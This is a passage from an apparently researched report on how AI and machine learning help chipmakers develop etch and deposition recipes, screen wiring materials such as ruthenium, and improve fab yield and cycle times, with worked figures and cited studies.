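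But an agent could wrongly conclude that it had succeeded. In the median run, growth was 2% below the true maximum, and in a quarter of the runs with o3 it was at least 5% below. The worst results came from a process in which both gases reacted slowly. Starting from doses of 0.2 seconds, the GPT-5 agent stopped at an average of 86% of the maximum. Growth rises so gradually in such a process that the agent probably mistook a slow increase for the final plateau.

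Results also varied widely between identical runs. For the same slow process, the dose times chosen by the o3 agent had a standard deviation of about a second, or roughly 30% of the average. In one set of ten runs, three ended with dose times that the agent had never tried.

In a more worrying test, the film never quite stopped growing by itself. This can make the film uneven, because it grows faster in places that receive more gas. The o3 agent recognised the problem in only three to six of every ten runs, depending on how strong the unwanted growth was. Its reasoning was mostly sound, but in many runs it had not tried doses long enough to reveal the problem. An engineer could reduce the risk of missing the problem by always requiring one very long dose.

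Prior knowledge reduced the number of experiments needed. For one process, the o3 agent needed an average of 21 experiments without a suggested starting point. A one-sentence hint, such as that the precursor had a low vapour pressure, reduced the average to between 13 and 16.

Yanguas-Gil's review *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes a test of chemical knowledge in which an agent had to choose the right gases for a requested film from those connected to a reactor. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-3.5 scored 0.39, GPT-4o 0.72 and o3 0.96. The models did worse on chemistry that is rare in the literature or counterintuitive, such as using an oxidising gas to grow a pure metal. This could be a handicap at new nodes, where engineers often need unfamiliar materials.

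The Argonne task was much easier than Lam's because the agent had only two numbers to find, and more of either gas never reduced growth. Yanguas-Gil concludes that language models have no significant advantage over simple rules or conventional machine learning for routine optimization of this kind. They do have the advantage of responding to requests and hints in ordinary language. Newer models would probably do better, but these results are little evidence of how language models would handle an etch with eleven interacting settings.

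Engineers can also put knowledge into an algorithm without a language model. Hu, Li and colleagues, in *Physics-Informed Bayesian Optimization Framework for Etching Rate and Surface Roughness Co-optimization*, did this for a simulated silicon etch with two settings, power and pressure. They assumed that the etch rate rises with the product of the two:

etch rate = *a* × pressure × power + *b* + correction

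The algorithm estimates *a* and *b* from the data and uses a flexible statistical model for the correction. None of the eight initial runs met the target, but the ninth run did. The target lay outside the range of the earlier results, where a purely statistical model would have had little data to rely on.

Gu and colleagues report an even larger gain on an etch with the same targets as Lam's. Their method needed five tries, compared with at least 20 for Lam's combination of expert and algorithm and 84 for a senior engineer. But they had first trained it on an emulator, a learned model of the machine, and the five tries do not include the data used to build that emulator. The machine was also simulated. The result suggests that a good model can replace many experiments, but a fab would first need enough data to build one.

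### Tests on real machines

Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* that a real machine may not behave as its records show. They let an agent based on Anthropic's Claude write recipes for a deposition machine that made X-ray mirrors by sputtering, in which ions knock atoms off a block of material and the atoms settle on the sample. Each mirror had 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, and each pair was meant to be 6.85 nanometres thick.

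The agent calculated its first recipe from the laboratory's recorded deposition rates. The pairs came out about 20% too thick on two separate samples, mainly because carbon was settling 30% faster than the records indicated. The agent then fitted a simple formula to the measurements:

thickness = rate × (time − delay)

It estimated a delay of 6.07 seconds and a carbon rate of 0.0552 nanometres per second. To get the required 5.38 nanometres of carbon, it shortened the deposition from 133.4 to 103.6 seconds. It corrected the ruthenium the same way. The error fell to 2.3%, then to 0.8% after another correction. Three earlier mirrors made with identical timing had differed by 1.7%, so the last improvement may be partly luck.

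A competent technician could have made the same correction, so the test is more interesting as evidence that a general-purpose model can operate an unfamiliar machine and learn from a real measurement. People still had to load the samples, measure the mirrors and sometimes intervene. The agent once completed an entire run on an empty holder because nobody had loaded a sample and it could not detect this. Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, although the team set the 3% limit for success before making any mirrors.

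In *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025), Leeftink, Doll and colleagues used Bayesian optimization on production wafers to tune laser dicing, which cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. The algorithm chose eleven settings, the same number as in Lam's game, and had to balance cutting speed against keeping the chips strong and free of cracks and chipped edges. To save effort, it started with quick microscope inspections and used strength tests, which destroy the chips, only after it had narrowed the search.

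| Method | Wafers per hour | Cuts with chipped edges |
|---|---|---|
| Expert, starting from a standard recipe | 3.01 | 1% |
| Algorithm, best recipe tested during the search | 2.81 | 2% |
| Algorithm, best recipe predicted by its final model | 3.25 | 10% |
| Expert, improving on that prediction | 4.03 | 5% |

All four recipes met the requirements. On its own, the algorithm found a process 8% faster than the expert's, and one round of changes by an engineer raised this to 34%. The computer went first and the human last, the reverse of the order in Lam's experiment. The algorithm tried combinations that went against common engineering beliefs, which may have helped by giving the expert a starting point that an engineer would not have chosen.

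The search took about three weeks and four wafers. An engineer usually needs two to four weeks and two or three wafers, so the algorithm saved skilled labour but little or no time. The machine still had to cut every sample, and a technician had to inspect each one.

The best evidence on an etch closer to those in advanced chips comes from *Knowledge-guided generative surrogate modeling for high-dimensional design optimization under scarce data* (Wang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration with Samsung engineers. The researchers had results from only 34 real experiments on deep, narrow contact holes, with 17 settings per recipe. They trained a surrogate model to predict five measures of the hole's quality and tested it on experiments they had left out of the training.

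Without any other knowledge, the model's average relative error was 56%. When the researchers added the engineers' knowledge of which measures should rise or fall with each setting, the average fell only to 50%. The added knowledge helped with three of the measures but not with the other two, whose relative errors rose from 17 to 39% and from 9 to 45%. Wang and colleagues describe the performance on those two as comparable, since their absolute errors rose much less. An engineer who has to keep a hole within 5% of its target width could not rely on such a model, though it might still help to rule out bad recipes.

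### Simulating the chamber

If simulations were accurate enough, engineers could try thousands of recipes without using any wafers. For now, they use simulations mostly to understand trends and narrow the choices, because the calculations are slow and often inaccurate.

Applied Materials, one of Lam's main competitors, says its simulations of how surfaces change during processing run up to 35 times faster on Nvidia hardware. At that speed, a calculation that took a week would take about five hours. As with Nvidia's mask software, the gain comes from running the physics on faster processors. Applied Materials then uses the results to train surrogate models that respond almost instantly when an engineer changes a setting.

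NVIDIA's *Using AI Physics for Technology Computer-Aided Design Simulations* describes surrogate models for etching built by the memory maker SK hynix. They represent the surface of the hole being etched as a network of connected points. At each time step, the model combines information from each point and its neighbours to predict how fast that part of the surface will move. The program then moves the points, redraws the network and repeats until the etch is finished. SK hynix chose this design because it needs less training data than many alternatives. Each point's movement depends mostly on its surroundings, so a single simulated hole provides many training examples.

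Such models can cut the time for a simulation from hours to milliseconds, and SK hynix hopes to use them to compare tens of thousands of cases. NVIDIA does not say how closely the predictions match real wafers. A surrogate model trained on simulations will also learn their errors, as a network for mask correction does.

Those errors can be very large before engineers adjust the simulator to a particular machine. Jia, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data*, compared a simulator with real silicon trenches that were micrometres wide, like those used for connections between stacked chips. With its default values, the simulator's depth predictions were off by more than 80%. The researchers then adjusted eight numbers that describe how many particles reach the surface, fitting them separately for two recipes with about a dozen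 measured trenches each. On trenches not used in the fitting, the error fell to 2.5% for one recipe and 0.8% for the other.

A language model helped with the adjustment by suggesting new values based on the remaining errors, while a surrogate model screened other candidates. After ten rounds, random search alone had reached an error score of 1.86. Adding the language model reduced this to 0.77, adding the surrogate instead reduced it to 0.97, and adding both reduced it to 0.40. The language model helped most at the beginning, when the surrogate had too little data to be useful. The expert played much the same role in Lam's game. However, Jia and colleagues compared these methods on only one recipe and with one random seed.

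The test trenches differed from the others only in their width and the number of etching cycles. The gas flows, pressure and power stayed the same. The adjusted simulator can therefore predict what a known recipe will do to a new trench, but nobody has shown that it can predict the effect of a new recipe, which is what an engineer looking for a new recipe needs.

*Surrogate models to optimize plasma assisted atomic layer deposition* (2025), also from Argonne, found that cross-section images from just two experiments were enough to predict the necessary dose time to within 5%. This was for the simplest case, with one main reaction on the surface and one main way for the plasma's reactive particles to be lost.

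A production chamber is harder to predict, partly because it changes with use. Material from the plasma builds up on the walls and changes how often radicals that hit them stick or combine into less reactive molecules. After the chamber has processed a few hundred wafers, the same settings can send a different mixture of particles to the wafer than they did after cleaning. Parts also wear out and have to be replaced.

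*Wafer-Level Etch Spatial Profiling for Process Monitoring from Time-Series with Time-LLM* (2026) uses data from wafers etched in groups of ten without cleaning the chamber between wafers. The etch drifted from wafer to wafer, although the target conditions were identical. The settings do not fully describe a plasma, so engineers also record the light it gives off, whose colours reveal which particles are present. An AI model can use this light to follow changes in the chamber. But engineers can only observe the light during a run, so they can't use it to predict exactly how a new recipe will behave before they try it.

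Wafers vary too. If an earlier step leaves the mask slightly thinner or the opening slightly narrower, the same etch produces a different hole. Residue or damage from the etch can spoil a later step. A simulation of a single chamber leaves out most of these effects.

### Will data always be scarce?

Kanarik believes data will always be scarce to some extent. In the interview with Silicon Semiconductor, Kanarik argued that even a record of every process ever run might contain nothing from the small region an engineer cares about, because each new process has different films or a different machine. Old results also go out of date, since the same recipe run three years apart will probably give different results because of variables that nobody recorded.

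The mirror experiment supports this view. Besides the wrong deposition rates, Penkov and colleagues found a file attached to the wrong sample, conflicting versions of the same measurement, and no script or log for the sample marked as best. Equipment makers and fabs presumably keep better records than a university laboratory, but their archives must also contain results from machines that have since changed.

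However, the number of experiments an engineer needs depends on how much is still unknown. The mirror agent needed only a couple of measured samples to correct a 20% error because it could assume a simple relation between time and thickness. Hu and colleagues' algorithm did well for a similar reason. Knowledge from textbooks, simulations and other machines can therefore replace some experiments, even if none of it comes from the process being developed.

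AI will probably replace many more experiments at the beginning of process development than at the end. General knowledge of etching can rule out most of the 100 billion combinations, and language models already have a lot of it. But to find out whether a particular chamber, in its present condition, will make a hole 205 or 215 nanometres wide, engineers have to etch a wafer and measure it. They may have to do so again after the chamber has aged or a neighbouring step has changed.

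Lam's result fits this view fairly well. The algorithms saved money at the end of the search, where the expert's knowledge no longer helped. If a language model could also do the expert's part, a company could develop more recipes with the same number of engineers. Spending on wafers would fall further only if the model started the search better than a senior engineer does, and nobody has yet shown this for a difficult etch on real wafers.

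Even a large cut in the time needed to develop each recipe may bring a new node forward by much less. Different teams can develop many steps at the same time, so the schedule depends on the hardest ones. Engineers then have to run all the steps together, which takes months each time, and may have to change recipes that worked well on test wafers. Better initial recipes could reduce the number of these runs, but by how much depends on how many of the remaining problems come from single steps rather than from interactions between steps.

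## New materials and transistor structures: from calculation to factory

Engineers can often improve a known material by changing its recipe, but some materials work badly at small sizes however carefully a fab makes them. Copper wires conduct worse as they get narrower, and silicon transistors leak more as they get shorter. To keep shrinking both, chipmakers have to bring new metals and new transistor structures into production, which has usually taken more than a decade. So far AI has mostly sped up the first step, calculating which materials look promising.

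### Why copper is reaching its limit

An advanced chip has more than 60 miles of copper wiring, according to Applied Materials. This wiring uses a third of the chip's power, Semiconductor Engineering's *Interconnects Approach Tipping Point* reports. The resistance of a wire is:

resistance = resistivity × length / (width × height)

Halving the width and the height therefore quadruples the resistance of each millimetre. In very narrow wires, copper's resistivity rises too. An electron in copper travels about 39 nanometres on average before something deflects it. In a wire narrower than that, it often hits a surface or the boundary between two crystal grains first. For a wire of width *d*, a rough formula is:

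resistivity = ρ₀ × (1 + *c* × λ/*d*)

Here ρ₀ is the resistivity of a large piece of the metal, λ is the average distance between collisions, and *c* depends on the surfaces and grains. When *d* is much smaller than λ, the second term dominates, so the metal with the lowest product ρ₀ × λ conducts best. A large piece of ruthenium, a metal related to platinum, has four to five times the resistivity of copper. But its λ is only 6.7 nanometres, so its product is somewhat lower than copper's.

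Copper also needs a barrier layer to stop its atoms from drifting into the insulator. Semiconductor Engineering's *The End Of Copper Interconnects?* reports that the barrier must be at least 3 to 4 nanometres thick, which leaves 2 to 4 nanometres of copper in a 10-nanometre line. With a 3-nanometre barrier on each side, narrowing a line from 20 to 10 nanometres shrinks the copper from 14 to 4 nanometres. That loss of width alone multiplies the resistance by 3.5, rather than by 2 as it would without a barrier. Ruthenium needs no barrier, and it conducts better than copper in lines 17 nanometres wide or less.

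### From fins to stacked pairs

A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current. Below the switching point, the gate voltage must fall by at least 60 millivolts to cut this current tenfold. If the switching point is 0.3 volts and each tenfold cut takes 70 millivolts, the leakage at zero volts is about 1/19,000 of the current at the switching point. At 100 millivolts per tenfold cut, it is 1/1,000.

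Shorter transistors need more millivolts on the gate for each tenfold drop in current, because the gate has less control over the channel, the strip of silicon that carries the current. Thinner channels restore some control. With gates shorter than about 10 nanometres, the silicon has to be well under 5 nanometres thick, according to *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials* (Wong, Koch and Chiang, 2026). The gate also has more control when it surrounds more of the channel. It covers three sides of a fin-shaped channel and all four sides of a sheet-shaped one.

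The next structure, the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), mainly saves space. Logic circuits use n-type and p-type transistors, which now sit side by side. A CFET stacks one on top of the other.

Imec's plans rely heavily on this change. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) puts the height of a standard cell at about 132 nanometres for N2 and 50 for A3, while the distance between gates falls only from 48 to 39. Together, these reductions would make cells 3.2 times as dense (2.64 × 1.23). If A3 arrives in 2038, twelve years after the roadmap's date for N2, density would grow by about 10% a year. That is faster than today's 6%, but these are a research centre's targets, and most of the gain comes from making cells shorter, which depends on stacking.

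CFETs already work in the laboratory. At a conference in June 2026, Samsung presented stacked transistors with a gate spacing of 42 nanometres, and Intel presented simple circuits at 45 nanometres, according to the VLSI Symposium's *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026). One difficulty is that when engineers build the upper transistor second, the heat can damage the lower one. IBM presented a lower transistor at the same conference that remained stable above 900 °C.

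Laboratory demonstrations have usually come long before volume production:

| Structure | Early demonstration | Production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | 1998, University of California, Berkeley | 2011, Intel | 13 |
| Stacked sheets | 2003, Samsung | 2022, Samsung | 19 |
| Stacked pairs (CFET) | 2020, Intel | about 2033, imec's forecast | 13 |

These intervals depend heavily on the starting date chosen. Hitachi built a fin-like transistor in 1989, which would make the first interval 22 years. IBM and its partners showed sheets in roughly their present form in 2017, only five years before Samsung's first production. Samsung's first version was a low-volume process, and TSMC didn't reach volume production with sheets until late 2025.

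Chipmakers spent some of these years waiting rather than solving problems, because they had little reason to adopt fins while flat transistors still worked, or sheets while fins did. But CFETs have also been delayed. Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans* describes an earlier imec roadmap that had them arriving with the A10 node in 2028. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that imec now expects them at A7 in 2033. imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* explains that stacking makes manufacturing much more complex, so chipmakers have to keep using sheets for at least three generations.

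A company can know that a structure works and still struggle to manufacture it. The Japanese start-up Rapidus has made working sheet transistors but is reportedly having trouble combining them into working memory cells (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). Rapidus planned to begin mass production in 2027, five years after Samsung started making such transistors.

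### Ruthenium's route to the factory

*Finite Size Effects in Highly Scaled Ruthenium Interconnects* (2017) reported ruthenium wires with a cross-section of 33 square nanometres. Imec (2018) proposed ruthenium wiring for the 3-nanometre node and beyond, but chipmakers have since reached the 2-nanometre node with copper.

One reason is that ruthenium works best with a different manufacturing method. Fabs have no practical way to etch copper, so they cut trenches in the insulator and fill them with metal. With ruthenium, they can lay down a film and etch the wires out of it. According to imec's *The promise of semi-damascene for future interconnects*, the centre filed a patent on such a method in 2017 and presented it in 2020. In 2022 its researchers connected two layers of wires at a pitch (the distance from one wire to the next) of 18 nanometres.

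The film also has to stick, and ruthenium deposited by sputtering adheres poorly to silicon dioxide, a common insulator. Researchers at Keio University in Japan found that a lower deposition pressure gave a denser film with less resistance but made adhesion worse. Imec puts a nanometre of titanium nitride under the ruthenium to help it stick. Semiconductor Engineering's *Ruthenium Interconnects On Tap* explains that the way engineers deposit this layer changes the ruthenium's grains and resistance, and that any titanium nitride left between the wires can cause leakage.

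Taller wires have less resistance, but the etch attacks their sides and sometimes breaks them. In 2024 imec reduced the breaks by putting less than a nanometre of titanium nitride or tungsten in the middle of the ruthenium. Tighter spacing still caused more failures. With wires four times as tall as wide, over 90% of the test structures passed a leakage test at a 20-nanometre pitch, but only 50% passed at 18 nanometres.

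Fabs also have to contain any new metal, because stray metal atoms in silicon can ruin transistors. They usually give the metal its own machines and check the backs of wafers for contamination before moving them to the next step. Ruthenium is hard to clean off because it resists most chemicals, and strong oxidisers can turn it into a toxic vapour. These precautions make even a trial in a production fab expensive.

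Meanwhile, copper has kept improving. Samsung replaced the cobalt lining of its copper wires with a ruthenium-cobalt one and reported 87% fewer voids and 14% lower line resistance. Applied Materials announced in 2024 that ruthenium had entered high-volume production for the first time, but in these linings, not as the wires themselves. Putting the power wiring on the back of the chip, as in A16, could postpone the switch to ruthenium wires by another node.

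Zsolt Tokei, who has led much of imec's wiring research, told Semiconductor Engineering that ruthenium performs slightly better than copper even at a pitch of 36 nanometres. But no chipmaker would replace all its copper equipment for a slight improvement. The investment makes sense only if the new method will last for several nodes.

The results are now much better. Wong and colleagues report that imec made two-layer ruthenium wiring at a 16-nanometre pitch with a yield above 80%. Samsung got 99% of the crystals in a ruthenium film to point the same way, which cut the resistance of very fine lines by 46%. According to 김 (2026), in *반도체 배선 저항 45% 뚝*, a team from the Korean institute GIST, Samsung and MIT used traces of carbon in August 2026 to guide the growth of metal crystals so that they aligned on a disordered insulator, which cut resistance by 45%. This is useful because a chip's insulators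 have no regular crystal structure for the metal to follow.

Imec's roadmap keeps copper until A14 in 2028 and then switches to ruthenium, according to Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034*. If chipmakers follow it, ruthenium wires will arrive with A10 between 2028 and 2033, 11 to 16 years after imec's patent.

### Accelerated ageing

Before a chipmaker can use ruthenium wires, it has to show that they will last for years. Tokei says only chipmakers can prove this, because it depends on their own fabs.

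One danger is electromigration. Moving electrons push metal atoms along the wire until a gap opens. Engineers don't wait ten years to see whether this happens. They use high temperatures and currents to make wires fail sooner, then estimate the normal lifetime with a formula known as Black's equation:

lifetime = *A* × *j*^(−*n*) × e^(*E*/*kT*)

Here *j* is the current per unit area, *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. *E* is the energy an atom needs to move, and engineers fit *A* and *n* to their measurements.

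The time saved depends heavily on *E*. In a 2025 test, imec's ruthenium connections survived 135 hours at 330 °C without a failure. Counting only the effect of temperature, this would be equivalent to about 460 years at 105 °C if *E* were 0.9 electronvolts, but only 15 years if *E* were 0.6. Engineers find *E* by comparing lifetimes at several temperatures, so they need some of the wires to fail. A test without failures is encouraging, but it gives only a minimum lifetime.

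Rare failures are another problem. A standard qualification test runs 231 chips at 125 °C for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Even if every chip survives, the true failure rate could be as high as 3/231, or 1.3%, at 95% confidence. Engineers can test special structures with many more wires, but they still have to extrapolate to a chip with billions of connections.

A very hot test could miss some kinds of damage. As a wafer cools after processing, the metal shrinks more than the insulator around it, and the resulting tension can slowly pull a wire apart. Higher temperatures make the atoms move faster but ease the tension, so this damage is often quickest at moderate temperatures. A hot test can also cause failures that would never happen in normal use. *Revealing the Origins of Thermally Induced Anomaly* investigates unexpected behaviour seen when researchers heated ruthenium wires with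 an 18-nanometre pitch.

The tests take weeks or months, which is short compared with ruthenium's decade of development. The delay grows when a wire fails, because engineers then need another learning cycle. AI might predict some failures from small early changes in resistance, but that would require examples of wires that failed in the same way, and few exist for a new material.

### Faster calculations

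Researchers calculate a material's properties before anyone makes it. NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that its cuEST software made TSMC's chemistry simulations 50 times faster on average. A calculation for Applied Materials that took five days on 64 processor cores now takes about two hours on one graphics processor, according to NVIDIA's *Advancing Semiconductor Innovation Across Materials Engineering and Manufacturing*.

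Like most of cuLitho's speed-up, this gain does not come from AI, and it allows only modestly larger simulations. In the usual form of density functional theory, computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. A 50-fold speed-up therefore allows about 3.7 times as many atoms in the same time, or a block of material about 1.5 times as wide in each direction. The speed-up helps more when researchers compare many small systems, such as possible gases for growing a film.

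AI can handle much larger systems through learned interatomic potentials. Researchers train a neural network on thousands of these calculations, so that it predicts the energy of each atom from the positions of its neighbours. The total energy is the sum:

*E* = *E*₁ + *E*₂ + … + *E*ₙ

The program calculates the force on each atom from how this energy changes when the atom moves. Because each term depends only on nearby atoms, doubling the number of atoms just doubles the computation. This lets researchers simulate a growing film or a boundary between grains, which may involve many thousands of atoms.

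The networks are often least reliable in these cases. In *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that several general-purpose networks underestimated forces at surfaces and around defects because their training data came mostly from nearly perfect crystals. A small amount of extra data corrected much of the error. Researchers studying a new wiring metal would therefore need to add calculations of its surfaces and grain boundaries to the training data.

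### Predicted crystals and robotic laboratories

The largest claims for AI in this field concern new crystals. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind used neural networks to propose crystals and density functional theory to check them. They reported about 380,000 new stable materials, meaning that no mixture of known or predicted compounds with the same composition had lower energy. The same year, Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in California that reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

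Other chemists disputed both results. Leeman and colleagues (2024) re-examined the A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had not made any new materials. In many cases the target was an orderly arrangement of atoms, but the robot had probably made a known compound in which the same atoms are mixed at random. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri (2024) looked through the DeepMind crystals and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. These criticisms show that a low calculated energy, even if accurate, is weak evidence that a material is new or useful.

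Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, generates crystal structures to match a requested property instead of filtering a long list of candidates. The researchers requested a certain stiffness, made one of the resulting compounds and measured a value within 20% of the target. Mikkel Juelsholt later pointed out that chemists had known this compound since 1972 and that it was in the training data. The stiffness prediction was still fairly good, but the example is poor evidence that MatterGen can discover new materials.

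A robotic system at the University of Chicago is closer to what chipmakers need because it grows thin metal films. Researchers there reported in 2025 that it produced silver films with requested optical properties in an average of 2.3 attempts. But silver is a familiar material, and the robot did not have to make a wire or fit the film into a thousand-step manufacturing process.

Researchers still find many candidates for chip wiring with conventional calculations. *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (Maeng, Lim and colleagues, 2026) started with 2,106 ruthenium compounds from a public database and kept the 805 that were metallic, reasonably stable and simple in structure. It then calculated ρ₀ × λ and the energy that holds the atoms together, which indicates resistance to electromigration. In 61 compounds, neither value was more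 than 20% worse than copper's.

A compound of iridium and ruthenium had the best value of ρ₀ × λ, 37% lower than copper's. But chemists had made only 14 of the 61 compounds. Four of the 23 two-element candidates contain uranium or technetium, which are radioactive and would be undesirable in a fab. Maeng and colleagues note that their two measures leave out adhesion and compatibility with the manufacturing process, which caused much of the trouble with ruthenium.

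### Was the search ever the slow part?

Ruthenium's history suggests that getting a material into production takes longer than finding it. Researchers knew ruthenium was promising by 2017, but chipmakers still do not use it for wires in production. Researchers have also had other candidates for years. *Ab initio screening of metallic MAX ceramics for advanced interconnect applications* (2020) examined 170 compounds from one family, and *Exploring binary intermetallics for advanced interconnect applications using ab initio simulations* (2025) added compounds of two metals. A longer list would do little to help a chipmaker that still has to work out how to etch the metal it has already chosen.

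A better reason to use AI is that it could predict which candidate materials will fail later. Intel used cobalt for the finest wires of its 10-nanometre generation, then returned to copper with a cobalt coating for Intel 4 several years later. In Imec's experiments with aluminium compounds, small variations in composition within the film affected its resistance, an effect that a calculation for a perfect crystal would not reveal. Applied Materials has a simulator called Ginestra that uses atomic defects to predict how much devices will vary and how long they will last. NVIDIA reports that Ginestra now runs up to ten times faster, but does not say how many failures it has prevented.

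The time such predictions save depends on how companies test materials. Suppose three metals each need four years of factory development and only one will work. If a company tests them one after another and the good one comes last, ruling out the other two in advance saves eight years. If it tests all three at once, the same prediction saves money but no time. Chipmakers and research centres have studied cobalt, ruthenium and molybdenum partly in parallel, so the time saved is probably well below the maximum.

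The predictions also have to improve. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) describes nanoscale resistivity as still difficult to predict, even for pure ruthenium. If researchers still have difficulty calculating how a well-studied metal will conduct in a very thin film, they are unlikely to foresee how a new compound will behave after etching and years of use.

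AI may have more to contribute to the materials that could eventually replace silicon. These are sheets a few atoms thick, such as molybdenum disulphide, which should leak less current than silicon in very short transistors. Researchers are still looking for good contacts and insulators for them. Wong and colleagues list the lack of fast, realistic simulations as one of the obstacles to using these materials. Better models could speed up the choice of materials as well as the later engineering.

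The manufacturing problems are at least as large. Growing good sheets can take temperatures above 800 °C, so engineers often grow them elsewhere and transfer them to the wafer, which can damage the sheets. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that in June 2026 imec, ASML and TSMC made such transistors with production equipment, and 94% of them worked. That is impressive for a new material, but a processor has hundreds of millions of memory cells, and a standard cell needs six working transistors. If failures were independent, only 0.94⁶, or 69%, of the cells would work.

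## Yield: finding the cause of defects in a running factory

Silicon transistors fail much less often than these atom-thin ones, but a large chip has tens of billions of transistors, so few of the first chips on a new node may work. Engineers raise the yield by finding and removing the causes of defects.

Engineers developing a process recipe have too few results to learn from, while a fab in production has more data than anyone can read. Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs* describes machine learning as useful in both cases. So far, there is better evidence that it helps keep a good process working than that it helps get a new one to work.

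### From defects to yield

The simplest yield formula assumes that fatal defects land on the wafer at random:

*Y* = e^(−*A* × *D*)

Here *Y* is the yield, *A* is the area of the chip and *D* is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. A chip has *A* × *D* such defects on average, and the formula gives the chance that it has none.

A large AI chip covers about 8 square centimetres. At a density of 0.5 defects per square centimetre, the average chip has four defects, and only 1.8% of the chips work. If the density falls to 0.1, 45% work. A wafer has room for about 65 chips of this size, so at $30,000 a wafer, each working chip costs about $25,000 at the higher density and $1,000 at the lower. Defects ruin a much smaller share of small chips. For a chip of 1 square centimetre, the same reduction in defects raises the yield from 61% to 90%.

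Real yields are often better than the formula predicts, because defects tend to cluster on some chips and leave others clean, and because designers include spare circuits that can replace faulty ones.

Losses also multiply from one step to the next. If each of a thousand steps leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, only 0.999^1000, or 37%, survive them all. To keep 90%, each step must leave about 99.99% intact. A step that ruins one chip in a thousand therefore matters, even though it is hard to find among the others. Some defects, such as the random printing defects caused by too few photons, don't come from a faulty step.

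### How long a learning cycle takes

A full learning cycle takes at least as long as a wafer spends in the fab. Fabs often express this time in days per mask layer, where a layer is one printed pattern and its associated processing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, written before 7-nanometre production began, gives 1 to 1.5 days per layer for an average fab and 0.8 for the best. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that the start-up Rapidus puts the typical total for 2-nanometre chips at 120 days and promises to take 50.

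| Process | Days in the fab | Full cycles per year |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | about 40 | 9 |
| 14 and 10 nm | about 60 | 6 |
| 7 nm, forecast without EUV | 80–85 | 4 |
| 2 nm, typical according to Rapidus | 120 | 3 |
| 2 nm, Rapidus's target | 50 | 7 |
| 2 nm, Rapidus's target for priority lots | 15 | 24 |

The last column assumes that engineers wait for each result before starting the next wafers and that they need no time to analyse it. If the next attempt needs a new mask, they may lose more than a week while a mask maker produces it.

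Wafers spend most of their time in the fab waiting. They travel in lots of 25, and a lithography machine that needs a minute per wafer may keep the whole lot for 45 minutes. Lots also queue for machines. For a single machine with lots arriving at random, a textbook formula gives:

average wait = processing time × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. At 80%, the average lot waits four times as long as its processing takes, and at 95% it waits 19 times as long. Fabs do better by using several machines for the same step and planning when lots arrive. They still face the same trade-off, because the spare machines that shorten queues are very expensive.

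Long cycles also put more wafers at risk. The number of wafers in progress is the number started per month times the months each one takes. A fab that starts 50,000 a month has 200,000 in progress if each takes 120 days, but only about 83,000 if each takes 50. If engineers discover a fault only in the final test, many of the wafers still in the fab may already have it. INFICON's *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement* makes a similar point about the cost of changing a process while wafers are in it.

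One way to get answers sooner is to give an important lot priority at every machine. A priority lot goes through the same steps as any other, so most of the difference between Rapidus's 50 days for an ordinary lot and 15 for a priority lot must be waiting time. But each priority lot delays the rest, so a fab can't run many.

Engineers can also run a short loop, which includes only the steps they want to study. Rapidus had results from 2-nanometre transistors 12 days after its first lot entered the fab, according to Converge Digest. A finished chip takes longer than that by all the usual estimates, so the wafers had probably skipped most of the wiring. Short loops give results quickly but cannot reveal damage from the steps they leave out.

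The third shortcut is to measure wafers between steps. If a film is too thick, engineers can find out within hours instead of months.

Fabs seem to depend heavily on these shortcuts. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* estimates that a chip on an advanced node reaches commercial yield about a year after tape-out, compared with three to six months on older nodes. Only three full 120-day cycles fit in a year, so engineers must learn much of what they need from partial tests and from lots started before the previous results are in.

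### Process control at TSMC

TSMC uses machine learning to keep its processes steady. In its June 2026 announcement, NVIDIA reported that TSMC analyses hundreds of thousands of process parameters from thousands of steps. Software reduces them to a smaller set of inputs for models that help limit variation. TSMC's *Engineering Performance Optimization* describes systems that detect faults, adjust the equipment and keep machines of the same type matched. Matching matters because a large fab may have 40 etch machines, and the same recipe can give slightly different results on each.

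Inspection usually takes two stages. An optical machine scans the wafer quickly, and machine learning sorts the marks it finds into types of defect and harmless irregularities. Engineers then examine the unclear cases with an electron beam, according to SwissCognitive's *Improving Yield With Machine Learning* (2022). TSMC uses Nvidia's image software for part of this classification. In its packaging plants, where finished chips go into their housings, one classifier inside the processing machine sets bad parts aside during processing, and another checks the parts afterwards and can stop an entire batch, according to TSMC's *Machine Learning for Quality Management*.

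TSMC also uses Nvidia's processors to help schedule production. A scheduler decides which lot each machine should take next, and every choice affects queues elsewhere. A better schedule can shorten waiting times without adding machines.

TSMC's virtual fab, FabTwin, is still exploratory. Quartz describes it as a simulation for comparing factory layouts before construction. It might prevent expensive planning mistakes, but it does not simulate the manufacturing process in a way that could predict which chips will fail.

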